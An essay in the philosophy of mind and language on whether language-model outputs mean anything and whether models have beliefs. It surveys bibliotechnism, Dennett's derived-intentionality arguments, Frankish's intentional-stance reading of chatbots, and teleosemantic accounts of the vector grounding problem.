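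The example shows that a name can refer when nobody is thinking of its bearer. But each Samuel once filled in a form, meaning himself, and the bank's software connects the message to that form. The calculator's engineers chose a rule that fixes which number each display stands for. Nobody filled in a form or chose a rule to connect "bats" with bats in a language model. The designers' intention must be much more general, something like that the output should count as English. That intention covers the sentence about bats, but it contributes very little to its meaning, because it only makes the string English, and English then supplies the meaning of every word.

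Truth is also a doubtful choice of purpose. Suppose a company builds a model to mislead people about animals, and it prints "Bats are birds." The sentence must be false to mislead anyone, so it has a truth-value even though the machine's job is not to print truths. Wheeler could fall back on his broader claim that language models use words the way they are supposed to be used. The misleading model does that too, but the standard for correct use again comes from English.

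Wheeler developed his view in opposition to Steffen Koch's. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), Koch argues that the names a model prints inherit their reference from the training text, through the kind of causal chain that connects speakers with earlier speakers. Wheeler objects that training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words. He compares it to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, a task in which what Kant meant doesn't matter. This comparison understates what training does, since counting "and" doesn't produce anything that then uses the word as philosophers do.

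Wheeler's evidence includes ChatGPT's answers to his questions about how it works, but those answers conflict. According to one, the weights preserve the same causal continuity that secures reference for human speakers, which is close to Koch's position. Koch makes clear in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, a later reply to another critic, that he too relies on design. People are free to stop using a name as others use it, so they need an intention to continue. Designers build a language model to continue the practices in its data, and he thinks this takes the place of that intention. Wheeler concedes that an exact duplicate of a language model that came together by accident, without any human writing in its past, would not produce truths. Neither philosopher, then, thinks that the meaning comes from the designers alone.

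### Text as a photocopy

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop the view that a model's output gets its meaning from the people who wrote its training text. They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. Their version, which they call bibliotechnism, includes the claim that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. If that is right, any meaning in a model's output must be derivative, like the meaning of a photocopy. A photocopied page refers to Shakespeare because it is causally connected to an author who wrote his name. It would still refer to him if the original had blown into a malfunctioning copier and nobody had intended to copy it.

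Accidents are therefore no trouble for this account, but new sentences are, because a copier only repeats what is already there. Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem through simpler programs. One picks words at random from human text and prints them in a row. They think each word keeps its meaning, since it is a copy, but the string as a whole has none, even if it looks like a sentence. Suppose that each of the six words in "Bats are mammals that can fly" makes up one word in a thousand of the text. On average the program would print them in that order once in

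1,000^6 = 10^18

attempts, and the result would be as much of a fluke as sand that the wind had blown into letters.

Another program replaces each name in a sentence that a person wrote, so that "Shakespeare was born in 1564" might become "Plato was born in 1564." Perhaps nobody had ever considered the new sentence, but Lederman and Mahowald judge it to be meaningful, and false. The program copies the words and preserves the structure that held the original together. They suggest that intelligibility holds the words together in a language model's output. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Grammar is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but unintelligible. As a rough test, they ask what would happen if the training text were different. Models trained on intelligible text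 produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A false answer passes the test because people can understand it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has a meaning, but only because the copier preserves the meaning of its input. If someone copied the book by hand and made serious enough errors, the meaning would be lost. A photograph of an ant's trail means no more than the trail did. To show that a language model doesn't preserve meaning, they imagine a language called English*, which has the same syntax and statistical patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, and would print the same strings. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility.

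The thought experiment needs to change whether the training text is intelligible, but it changes only what the text means, since speakers of English* understand their own texts. A photocopier would also fail this test. It would produce identical copies from a page of English and an identical-looking page of English*, yet each copy would still mean what its original meant, which is all Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of a copier. By the same reasoning, a model trained on English* would print sentences of English*, because a machine can pass on a meaning without detecting it.

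They also pose a dilemma about the word "understand". If a reader understands a string merely by finding a meaning for it, then every string is intelligible, because every string means something in some possible language, and intelligibility yields only ersatz meaning. If understanding requires the reader and the producer to arrive at the same meaning, nobody can understand a model's output, since the model means nothing by it. But Lederman and Mahowald specify English, an actual language, and rely on the text's causal history as well as its intelligibility. They say that a sentence written by the wind could be intelligible without being meaningful. The second half of the dilemma assumes that a string needs its producer's intentions to have meaning, which is the point in dispute.

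The requirement that a copier preserve its input exposes a weakness, though, because Lederman and Mahowald write as if a language model copied its words from particular originals. A photocopied "bat" comes from one original "bat", and the program that picks words at random also copies each word from a particular original. But when a language model prints "bats", the word depends on weights that every occurrence in the training text helped to shape, so there is no single original whose meaning it could preserve.

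Their own test suggests a repair. The model would probably still answer that bats can fly if its training had included no cricket reports, but probably not if it had included no text about the animals. If so, the printed word depends mainly on uses of "bat" for the animal, and could inherit its meaning from them. This repair works better for the running example than for "There is a bat in the hall", because both kinds of text might contribute to that sentence.

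### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald defend bibliotechnism only up to a point, because models can also invent names. They had GPT-4 choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give some facts. It produced "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If it does, it didn't inherit that reference from the training text, which they stipulate never uses the name for him. They add a case in which a model makes a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes it. Nobody could have written about those parts beforehand, since they didn't exist.

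A bibliotechnist who thinks such names refer has to say which other people supply the reference. They could be the people who rated the model's answers during fine-tuning. In reply, Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that a model without this training could probably do the task well enough to give us as much reason to think its names refer.

Meaning might also come from a system's creators. A precise thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and its maker's general intention seems to give that reading its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald imagine that Team A builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, while Team B builds the same model as a chatbot. They find it odd to conclude that only Team B's model could produce meaningful text in these cases. The conclusion seems less odd when compared with a flat-iron, which has different functions in different houses.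 A bibliotechnist could say that both models print meaningful English because of their training text, and that only the meaning of invented names depends on what the team wanted.

Perhaps the user, who asked for a new name for a historical figure, intended whatever name the model produced to refer to that figure. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining a program that feeds the model random prompts and happens to include this one. They think "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre. But they argued earlier that a string of randomly chosen words has no meaning as a whole. If so, the model would be responding to a meaningless string, and it is far from clear that its response would be about anyone.

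Lederman and Mahowald consider readers the most promising source of borrowed meaning. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold, roughly, that we should interpret a text in whatever way gives its interpreter the most knowledge. On this view, marks made by the wind mean nothing, because they are too random to teach anyone anything. Lederman and Mahowald reply by imagining a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a sound like the English word "rain". People could learn about the next day's weather from the frog, but it isn't speaking English. They leave open whether someone could amend the theory to exclude the frog but still count a language model's text as meaningful.

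One could also deny that the invented names refer, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view. The explanation they explore at most length is that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. If GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre, the case is no more puzzling than a person's choice of a nickname. Lederman and Mahowald appeal to interpretationism and don't claim that the model is conscious. According to interpretationism, a system has such attitudes if and only if supposing that it does explains its behaviour well. A good explanation here makes accurate predictions, covers a wide range of circumstances and is easy to use. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model may then print that Lu teaches students and reads French. This is much easier to predict by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor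 than by calculating with its weights.

Lederman and Mahowald treat the invented names as some evidence that models have attitudes. The strength of that evidence depends on whether "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Most of the description also fits Louis de Saint-Just, who sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was guillotined on the same day. If the name stands for whoever fits the text, it may not single out either man, and we can explain how it works without appealing to an intention. If it refers to Robespierre in particular, something besides the text must make it so. One could restart the conversation from the same point many times and ask the model whom it had described. The claim that the model had a belief about Robespierre would be stronger if it named him consistently and weaker if its answers varied.

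Jessica Pepp's work on names suggests that the capacity to have an object in mind is a more basic requirement than an intention. Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, separates two claims that she finds in Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. The first is that a name refers, on a particular occasion, because the speaker is thinking of something. The second is that thinking of something requires a means of identifying it. Someone who accepts only the first claim can say that a person who knows nothing that distinguishes Robespierre from Saint-Just may still have Robespierre in mind. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, counts Pepp among the philosophers influenced by Keith Donnellan who reject Saul Kripke's view that a name refers to whatever its uses trace back to.

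*Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp 2025) begins with the criticisms that Donnellan and Kripke both made of description theories, on which a name refers to whatever fits a description that speakers associate with it. If having an object in mind is enough to refer to it, the name "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre because an internal state about him led the model to print it, even if the model intended nothing. This would not rescue bibliotechnism as it stands, since the reference would no longer come from the people who wrote the training text. It would also require an account of how a state inside the model came to be about Robespierre.

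In her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes between the meaning words get from a speaker's beliefs and intentions and the meaning they have in the language. She argues that human speech has both, while a language model's output has only the second, and that this meaning is not an illusion. Her view fits the sentence about bats, because all its words are English. It doesn't explain how "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre, because the name had no such use in English before GPT-4 printed it.

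## Dennett's view that human meaning is derived too

People can give meaning to a machine only if they have meaning themselves. Like Searle, most philosophers who trace a chatbot's meaning to its makers, authors or readers assume that human minds have meaning in their own right. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), who debated the point with Searle for years, disagreed. He granted that machines have only derived intentionality, but argued that people do too, because natural selection designed them. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, calls this strategy surprising, since the standard way to defend the view that computers can think is to deny that their intentionality is derived.

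### A drinks machine moves to Panama

Dennett's main example, from 1987, is the coin tester in an American drinks machine. He calls it a "two-bitser", because "two bits" is slang for a quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a physical state, which Dennett labels Q, and accepts the coin. Q signals, roughly, that a US quarter has just arrived. The signal is sometimes wrong, because certain metal slugs also put the device into Q. As with the clock that showed the wrong time, this counts as a mistake only because the people who design, own and use the device want it to detect quarters.

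Suppose someone ships the device to Panama, where the local coin is the quarter-balboa. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two apart. The holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chooses the device because it will detect quarter-balboas. It accepts all three of the objects below in both countries, but different acceptances are mistakes:

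| Object inserted | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Mistake | Correct |
| Metal slug | Mistake | Mistake |

Nothing inside the device has changed. An engineer who took it apart would find no difference between it and a tester specially ordered by the Panamanian government. Even if it had a counter still showing ten years of American coins, Dennett thinks it would be right about the first quarter-balboa it accepted, because the franchise holder chose it for that job. If it had reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance would mean nothing. Its states would begin to signal quarter-balboas only after someone noticed it was useful there and put it to work.

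Jerry Fodor told Dennett that such cases were irrelevant, because he thought Searle was right that artifacts of this kind have only derived intentionality. But Dennett wanted to apply the same rules to people. He imagines that Jones, who knows horses, travels to a planet with "schmorses", a different kind of animal that looks just like a horse. When Jones sees one, he might mistakenly believe that it is a horse or correctly believe that it is a schmorse. Dennett says that anyone who is sure Jones must really be in one state or the other, even if nobody could find out which, believes in original intentionality.

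Dennett doubts that there is always a fact about what a word means. He describes a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes. The gas has always been methane, but the tribe knows no chemistry. When visitors show them acetylene, a related gas, they call it glug too. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas of that family. Dennett thinks nothing about the tribe settles which of these it means, so there is no answer for the visitors to discover.

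He is probably right about glug, but this doesn't show that the tribe's meaning is derived. The word clearly applies to marsh gas and not to fish. A believer in original intentionality could accept that a thought has vague edges and still hold that its content doesn't come from anyone else.

### The robot that guards its sleeping owner

Dennett's second thought experiment concerns someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. The only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401, and the capsule will need power and protection for more than 400 years. A fixed installation could not get out of the way if someone decided to build a freeway through it. The owner therefore designs a giant robot that can carry the capsule, find energy and move away from danger.

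Because its owner will be asleep, the robot has to form its own plans. It may compete or ally with other robots for fuel, and may begin projects that last a century. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. Dennett expects it would have to monitor and report on its own internal states, and would do well in conversation. Yet anyone who thinks artifacts have only derived intentionality must say that the robot doesn't really plan or decide anything, because its states have meaning only through the purpose its owner gave it.

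Dennett then points out that people resemble the robot. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes organisms as "survival machines" for their genes, and people's interests can conflict with those of their genes, just as the robot's projects can conflict with its owner's needs. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived, so is ours. He holds that neither a shopping list on paper nor one in someone's head has intrinsic meaning, and that both get whatever meaning they have from their role in a larger scheme of purposes.

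One difference is that the robot's owner had a plan, while natural selection has no foresight and genes understand nothing. Dennett admitted that it seems embarrassing to derive real meaning from genes, which have purposes only figuratively. He answered that selection can favour a trait for a reason nobody has in mind. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because of their rhythm, though nothing represented that reason at the time. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, Dennett discusses a critic's complaint from 1868 that, on Darwin's theory, one can make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett accepts this and compares it to Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

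The robot story makes a good case for treating people and sophisticated robots alike, but a weaker one that both have only derived intentionality, because that conclusion relies on the premise that no artifact could have original intentionality. Someone who rejects the premise can conclude that the robot and its owner both have original intentionality. The philosopher Fred Dretske came close to this view. He told Dennett that an artifact could not have original intentionality when it was first created but could acquire some by learning.

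### Two senses of "derived"

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that some intentionality must be original. *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post about whether a notebook can be part of someone's mind, quotes his argument that derived intentionality must eventually come from something whose intentionality is original, just as a photocopied image must eventually come from something that isn't a photocopy. A reader's comment below the post adds Haugeland's definition of derived intentionality as intentionality that a state gets from something else with the same content.

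By this definition, the coin tester's intentionality is derived, because its American owners have thoughts about quarters. But natural selection has no thoughts. When a person believes that bats can fly, nothing in evolutionary history had that content first and passed it on. The person's belief therefore has original intentionality in Haugeland's sense, even if it depends on an evolved brain. The robot may also have some original intentionality, since its owner never thought about the allies it would choose two centuries later.

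Fred Adams makes a similar point in a comment on the same post. He says that Dennett and others confuse two kinds of derivation. A state is causally derived if some process produced it, and semantically derived if someone with a mind gave it its meaning. The first mind on Earth had causes, but Adams, who notes that he is not a theist, sees no earlier mind that could have given its thoughts their content. He would apply the same standard to machines. To have a mind, a machine would need symbols that mean something to it, and not only to its programmers, because of its own interactions with its environment.

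Adams and Kenneth Aizawa had already defended original intentionality in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2005). They find four claims in Dennett's essay "The Myth of Original Intentionality":

1. Humans lack original intentionality.
2. Humans have only derived intentionality.
3. Original and derived intentionality do not really differ.
4. Nothing at all has original intentionality.

They argue that Dennett establishes none of these for the contents of thoughts. The claims also fit together badly. If there is no distinction between the two kinds of intentionality, it makes no sense to say that humans have only one of them. And the first claim does not imply the second, because humans might have neither kind.

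The robot story supports the second claim only if evolution gives thoughts their content the way owners give a coin tester its content. Adams and Aizawa allow that human development may produce some innate representations, but deny that these are representations for the genes, because genes don't use representations. They also point out that even if language came first and thoughts got their content from it, language itself would have underived content.

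Their criticism succeeds against the comparison with the owner, but it does not explain what gives a thought its content if no earlier thinker does. Menary (2010) objects that Adams and Aizawa have no naturalistic theory of this, though their view of the mind needs one. Adams refers to the theories of Dretske and Fodor, which try to explain content through causal and informational links between symbols and things. Dennett thought each theory either fails or tacitly relies on what evolution designed a state to do.

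Nanay objects to the biology instead. If human intentionality derives from natural selection, selection must at least partly explain why people have it. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that selection can't explain why an individual has a trait. Suppose an animal has two offspring. One has a useful new trait and passes it to a daughter, while the other lacks the trait and dies. According to Sober, the daughter has the trait because of mutation and inheritance, and her uncle's death has nothing to do with it, because selection only eliminates individuals. Karen Neander replies that selection helps to explain traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Nanay sides with her elsewhere, but objects here that Dennett depends on a controversial claim. This seems less serious for a trait as complex as the human brain, which took many steps to evolve, because selection made the later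 steps more likely by spreading the results of the earlier ones. Nanay also objects to the structure of Dennett's explanation, and that objection doesn't depend on Sober being right. He adds that selection could help to explain human intentionality without making it derived.

### What it takes to have beliefs

Dennett's positive account of belief starts from three ways of predicting what things will do, which he calls stances. In the physical stance, we use a thing's physical state and the laws of nature. In the design stance, as with the radio, we assume that its parts will work as designed. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs.

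In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) gives the example of a thirsty animal near water. If it can perceive the water, we expect it to go there, unless we think it also believes that a predator is waiting. The intentional stance doesn't predict the animal's speed or path, but its rough predictions are easy to make and often correct. A chess player facing a computer likewise has no practical alternative to asking what the machine is trying to do.

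For Dennett, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. It need not be conscious or contain anything like a sentence that states the belief. Frankish describes two restrictions. We shouldn't use the intentional stance if another stance could feasibly predict the behaviour just as well, and we shouldn't attribute more detailed beliefs than the predictions require. A thermostat may act when it "believes" that something is too hot, but it can't tell rooms from boilers, so we have no reason to attribute beliefs about rooms to it. Dennett says only that it believes the something is too something, because strictly it doesn't even have a belief about heat.

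Searle thought that this account confuses real intentionality with as-if intentionality. A thirsty person really wants water, but a gardener who calls a lawn thirsty means only that it needs watering, since the lawn wants nothing. If useful descriptions were enough, Searle argued, we could credit almost anything with a mind, including water that "looks for" the easiest way downhill. Dennett's first restriction excludes the water, because basic physics already predicts that it will run downhill. It does not exclude the thermostat as easily, and Dennett accepted that a thermostat has beliefs of a very thin sort. He argued that any line between systems that have beliefs and systems that it is merely convenient to treat as if they did would be arbitrary.

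That defence is weak on its own, because day and night are different even though no exact moment separates them. But Searle also needs to say more about the difference, since a lawn is an easy case. Dennett's robot plans, learns and explains itself for 400 years, and comparing it with a lawn doesn't show what the robot lacks.

Another worry is that someone alone in the universe could surely have thoughts, with nobody there to interpret them. According to the 2009 blog post, Adams and Aizawa think Dennett never adequately addresses this problem of the "lone thinker". But Dennett did not say that an interpreter has to be present. He thought that interpretation picks out patterns that really exist in what a system does, so a lone thinker's behaviour would have the pattern whether or not anyone used it to make predictions.

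### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish uses Dennett's account to ask what language models are doing. He calls it a shallow theory of belief because it makes no specific claims about a system's internal workings. Deep theories treat a belief as an internal state that represents the world and helps to cause behaviour. Frankish chooses a shallow theory partly because he thinks it fits ordinary practice, and partly to give language models the benefit of the doubt.

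Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. In reply to related questions, it answered that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a reader whose favourite author was Balzac should go there to see where he was married. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by supposing that the model believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Similarly, if a model believes that bats are flying mammals, we can predict that it will answer that they feed their young on milk and will object to a list of birds that includes them. Frankish admits that the evidence is not always so consistent, since in one of his trials the model answered that the wedding was in Paris.

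A belief doesn't lead to action without a desire, and Frankish sees no reason to think a language model wants to inform or help anyone. On Dennett's account, we should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs. People want to communicate because they depend on others for survival. Frankish therefore attributes to the model a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative human speaker would, with answers that are informative, true, relevant and clear. Users can adjust the rules, for instance by asking for fiction or verse.

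On this view, the model prints "Bats are mammals that can fly" because it believes that bats can fly and that the sentence is a good move in the game. It does not assert anything or advise anyone. Frankish describes language models as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have many beliefs and hardly any desires.

Frankish's argument for a single desire is less secure than his argument for many beliefs. He recognises that we might explain people's words by the chat game too if we looked only at what they say. We attribute more desires to people because their words are connected with everything else they do. But the words of chatbots that search the web and run programs are also connected with other actions. If we could predict such a system much more easily by supposing that it wants to finish a task, we would have reason, by Dennett's test, to attribute that desire to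 it. The argument from needs would still count against doing so, but needs can't be essential, since Frankish is willing to say that the chess computer wants to play chess.

### Going whole hog

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject even this compromise. Stone and Stojnić quote their "Whole Hog Thesis", according to which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs, desires and knowledge. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from observations any user might make, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They argue that to answer a question, a speaker has to understand it, have some belief about the answer and intend to give it. Beliefs and intentions, they argue, require further mental states, so they conclude that ChatGPT has a complete set.

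This argument doesn't depend on Dennett's theory that having beliefs consists in being predictable in the right way. Cappelen and Dever treat a chatbot's behaviour as evidence that it has beliefs, and they leave open what beliefs are. They also set consciousness aside. They argue that either language models have original intentionality or a system can think without it.

They defend the first step against people who say that "ChatGPT understands questions" is loose talk, metaphor or pretence. They also deny that performing badly shows a lack of a mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. So a chatbot that sometimes invents facts could still believe other things.

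This reply removes an objection, but the observation remains a doubtful starting point. People also say that a drinks machine "thinks" a good coin is a fake, and nobody concludes that it has beliefs about money. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the drinks machine does too little to support further attributions, while a chatbot can explain its answer, correct it and apply it to a new case. That difference is real, but the argument then depends on the range of the chatbot's behaviour, and the observation that it "understood" adds little. Stone and Stojnić accept that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions, which is another reason not to treat such observations as neutral data.

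### Whether usefulness to an interpreter is enough

Engineers could in principle predict a language model's answer without attributing any beliefs to it. They could copy its weights, use the same random numbers to choose tokens and run the copy first. This would predict every word, while Frankish's method predicts only the general content. If a system had beliefs because attributing them was useful to an interpreter, the model would have beliefs for its users but not for these engineers.

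Dennett can avoid this result by appealing to patterns again. The engineers can use the copy to predict what the model will print next, but they have to run it again for every new question. Someone who supposes that the model believes bats are mammals can see what its answers have in common, and that pattern exists whether or not the engineers need it. This is a better view, but it changes the role of usefulness, which becomes a sign that the pattern exists. Lynne Rudder Baker noticed a similar shift in Dennett's account of rationality. Vermaas and colleagues report her objection that he presents rationality as something we attribute when we take the intentional stance, but often writes as if organisms simply have it.

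A pattern in behaviour may not be enough for belief. Defenders of deep theories will want to know what produces the pattern, since a machine that looked up every reply in a huge table could show the same one. Frankish's conclusion that language models have beliefs therefore depends on the shallow theory, which he adopted partly with them in mind.

The content of the beliefs is also uncertain. Frankish considers the objection that a player of the chat game has beliefs only about its pieces, which are words. The model might believe that the sentence "Bats can fly" helps to produce good replies, rather than that bats can fly. He suspects that both descriptions would predict the same text equally well, and that on a shallow theory they would then mean the same thing. But one belief is about animals and the other is about a sentence, and Dennett's test may not distinguish them if the model's only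 behaviour is printing text. There would be more evidence if the model controlled a camera in a cave and someone asked it to photograph the flying mammals, because only a belief about the animals would help to predict where it pointed the lens.

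## The view that meaning comes from a history of selection or training

A language model that only prints text might behave in the same way whether its states are about bats or just the word "bats". Some philosophers would distinguish the two cases by the history of the states. On their view, called teleosemantics (from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose), a state is about bats if evolution, learning or training kept it because of how it related to bats, for instance because it carried information about them. Supporters want to explain a state's content by causes and history, without appealing to an interpreter. They also have to explain error, since a state that could never be wrong would not represent anything.

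### Why information is not enough

The American philosopher Fred Dretske (1932–2013) started from the fact that one thing can carry information about another even if nobody reads it. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, for example. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) he defined this strictly. Given certain background conditions, a signal carries the information that a fly is present only if

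P(fly is present | signal) = 1

A signal carries the information that a fly is present only if the probability of a fly, given the signal, is 1. Such a signal can't be wrong, because if it ever occurs without a fly, that probability is below 1 and the signal never carried the information.

Certain cells in a frog's visual system fire when something small and dark moves past, and the frog snaps at it. In a pond the thing is usually a fly, but a frog will also snap at a pellet, and most people would call that a mistake. Suppose flies cause 95 of every 100 firings. The probability of a fly given a firing is then 0.95, not 1, so the firing doesn't carry the information that a fly is present. It does carry the information that something small and dark is moving, but that is true of the pellet too. And if the firing means "fly or pellet", the frog is right both times. Philosophers call this the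 disjunction problem, because adding an "or" to the content makes every mistake count as correct.

A looser definition, which requires only that a signal make a fly more likely than it was before, doesn't help. The frog's signal meets that requirement, but it also makes a pellet more likely, so the probabilities don't explain why the signal means a fly and is mistaken when a pellet triggers it.

Language models raise the same difficulty. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein apply several theories of representation, including theories based on information, to a model's activations. They find compelling evidence that the activations carry information about the world, because researchers can read facts about the world from them. This is evidence that the activations correlate with those facts, but to call an activation false, we also need a standard that it fails to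 meet.

### How function makes room for error

A function can supply that standard of correctness, as it does for a clock, and natural selection can give something a function without a designer. Past frogs that snapped when the cells fired got enough food to leave descendants with the same cells. If the function of the firing is to signal food, then firing in response to a pellet is an error.

This standard doesn't require a state to be right most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals may signal a predator again and again when none is there. Suppose that missing a real predator costs an animal 100 times as much as running away for nothing. If p is the probability of a predator, running pays whenever

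100 × p > 1 × (1 − p), that is, whenever p > 1/101

An animal does better to run even when the risk of a predator is about one percent. Even if most alarms were false, they would still be about predators, because the rare true ones explain why the species has the alarm.

It is harder to say what the frog's signal is supposed to indicate. The things past frogs ate were small, dark and moving, and they were also food. The American philosopher Ruth Millikan, in "Biosemantics" (1989), looks at the parts of the animal that use the signal. Snapping helps the frog only if there is food, so on her account the signal means something like "food here", and it is false when the frog sees a pellet. Karen Neander looks at what the detecting cells respond to. On her account the signal means that something small and dark is moving, so it is true of the pellet, and the frog's only mistake is swallowing it.

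Dretske and Millikan also disagree about which histories matter. For Millikan, a thing's "proper function" is, roughly, whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why there are more of them. Hearts and frogs' signals have proper functions through evolution, though Millikan allows for learning too. Dretske thought that an individual's own learning mattered most for thought. A hen may learn to run when it hears grain rattling in a bucket. At first, some state in its brain merely responds to the rattle. Once the hen has eaten from the bucket a few times, that state makes it run because the rattle has gone with grain. The state then has the function of indicating grain, and if the farmer fills the bucket with gravel, the state is wrong. Dretske preferred learning for a reason close to Sober's point about selection. Evolution explains why the world contains frogs that snap, but the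 hen's own past explains why this state makes this hen run.

Dretske applied this way of thinking to computers in "Machines and the Mental" (1985). He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, and held that people do the adding and use the machines as tools. The meaning of a calculator's symbols doesn't affect how it processes them. It would process a 7 the same way whether the 7 stood for apples, dollars or nothing. An engineer wired it to do so, and the wiring doesn't result from any past connection between the symbol and apples.

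Dretske's complaint fits machines that people program by hand. It fits a language model less well, because nobody wired the model to connect "bat" with flight. An algorithm adjusted the model's weights over a large amount of text and kept the adjustments that worked. If the calculator lacks learning, the model may have it. But Dretske also required that a state indicate something in the world and acquire its role because it does, and a language model learns from text rather than directly from the things the text describes.

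### The two conditions of the Vector Grounding Problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière address this question in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they circulated in 2023 and published in 2026. The title refers to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese can only go from one unknown symbol to the next. A language model processes vectors instead of symbols, but it could have the same problem.

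Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things people mean by "grounding." Words may connect with the things they refer to, with sensations and movements, with other words, with an understanding that two speakers share, or with entries in a database. They argue that only a connection with the things words refer to solves the problem. Linking the word "bat" to a mental picture of a bat, for instance, leaves open what makes the picture about bats.

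Drawing on teleosemantics, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to represent something in the world:

1. The state stands in appropriate causal-informational relations to that thing.
2. A history of selection has given the state the function of carrying this information.

They think language models meet the causal condition through the people who wrote the training text, since people also learn about many things secondhand. They add that even the form of text carries an imprint of the world. In "I came, I saw, I conquered", for instance, the order of the verbs matches the order of the events. The model depends on other people's contact with the world, but its states are still connected to the world through those people.

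Grindrod also sees little difference between a model's indirect links and many of our own. He finds the selection condition harder to meet, because the functions have to involve particular things in the world. He prefers to apply Millikan's theory of public language to the words that models produce.

### Training for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer by distinguishing a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, which concerns only language. Its ultimate functions are whatever it has to achieve by predicting tokens, and these can involve the world.

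Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is fine-tuning. The people who rank a model's answers usually follow norms that include honesty. In the most common method, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings, and then adjust the language model so its answers score well. Suppose raters prefer "Bats are mammals that can fly" to "Bats are birds". The adjustment tends to preserve internal states that helped produce the first answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking how things are. On their view, a model that later invents a fact has failed to perform one of its functions, and so it misrepresents.

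They don't require the model to be accurate overall, just as the nervous prey animal doesn't have to be, but they restrict the claim to subjects on which the raters cared about accuracy. They also suggest that helpfulness depends partly on how the world is, since instructions for mending a bicycle help only if they work on bicycles.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that teleosemantics became credible by explaining creatures without language, which evolution selected for tasks such as feeding and fleeing. He argues that it loses its explanatory force when selection is for adequate language, and that a model's history "borrows its world-connection from human raters". A theory can hold outside the cases that first supported it, so the origin of teleosemantics isn't a decisive objection. The point about raters is a stronger one, because a frog that keeps snapping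 at pellets goes hungry whether or not anyone notices the error, while a model that is wrong about bats is penalized only if a rater marks it down.

### Prediction alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text might be enough in some domains, without any raters. People can write about one state of the world in very many ways. Imagine a model that has to learn whether each of 1,000 animals can fly, and suppose that English has 500 ways to put each fact. It could memorise

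1,000 × 500 = 500,000 sentences

or it could store 1,000 facts and 500 ways of putting them, which makes 1,500 items. Training favours the cheaper method, so a model should come to track whatever lies behind the sentences.

One example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. When researchers altered its internal record of a square from "yours" to "mine", its predictions changed to fit the altered board. The record seems to be about the board because tracking the board made the network's predictions good.

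They also think a model can acquire a function during a single conversation. For example, a user might give it a few colour words with the numbers that computers use for those colours, then ask for the numbers for "cyan". The examples set a standard that depends on colours and not only on text, and the model adapts its activations to that standard without changing its weights.

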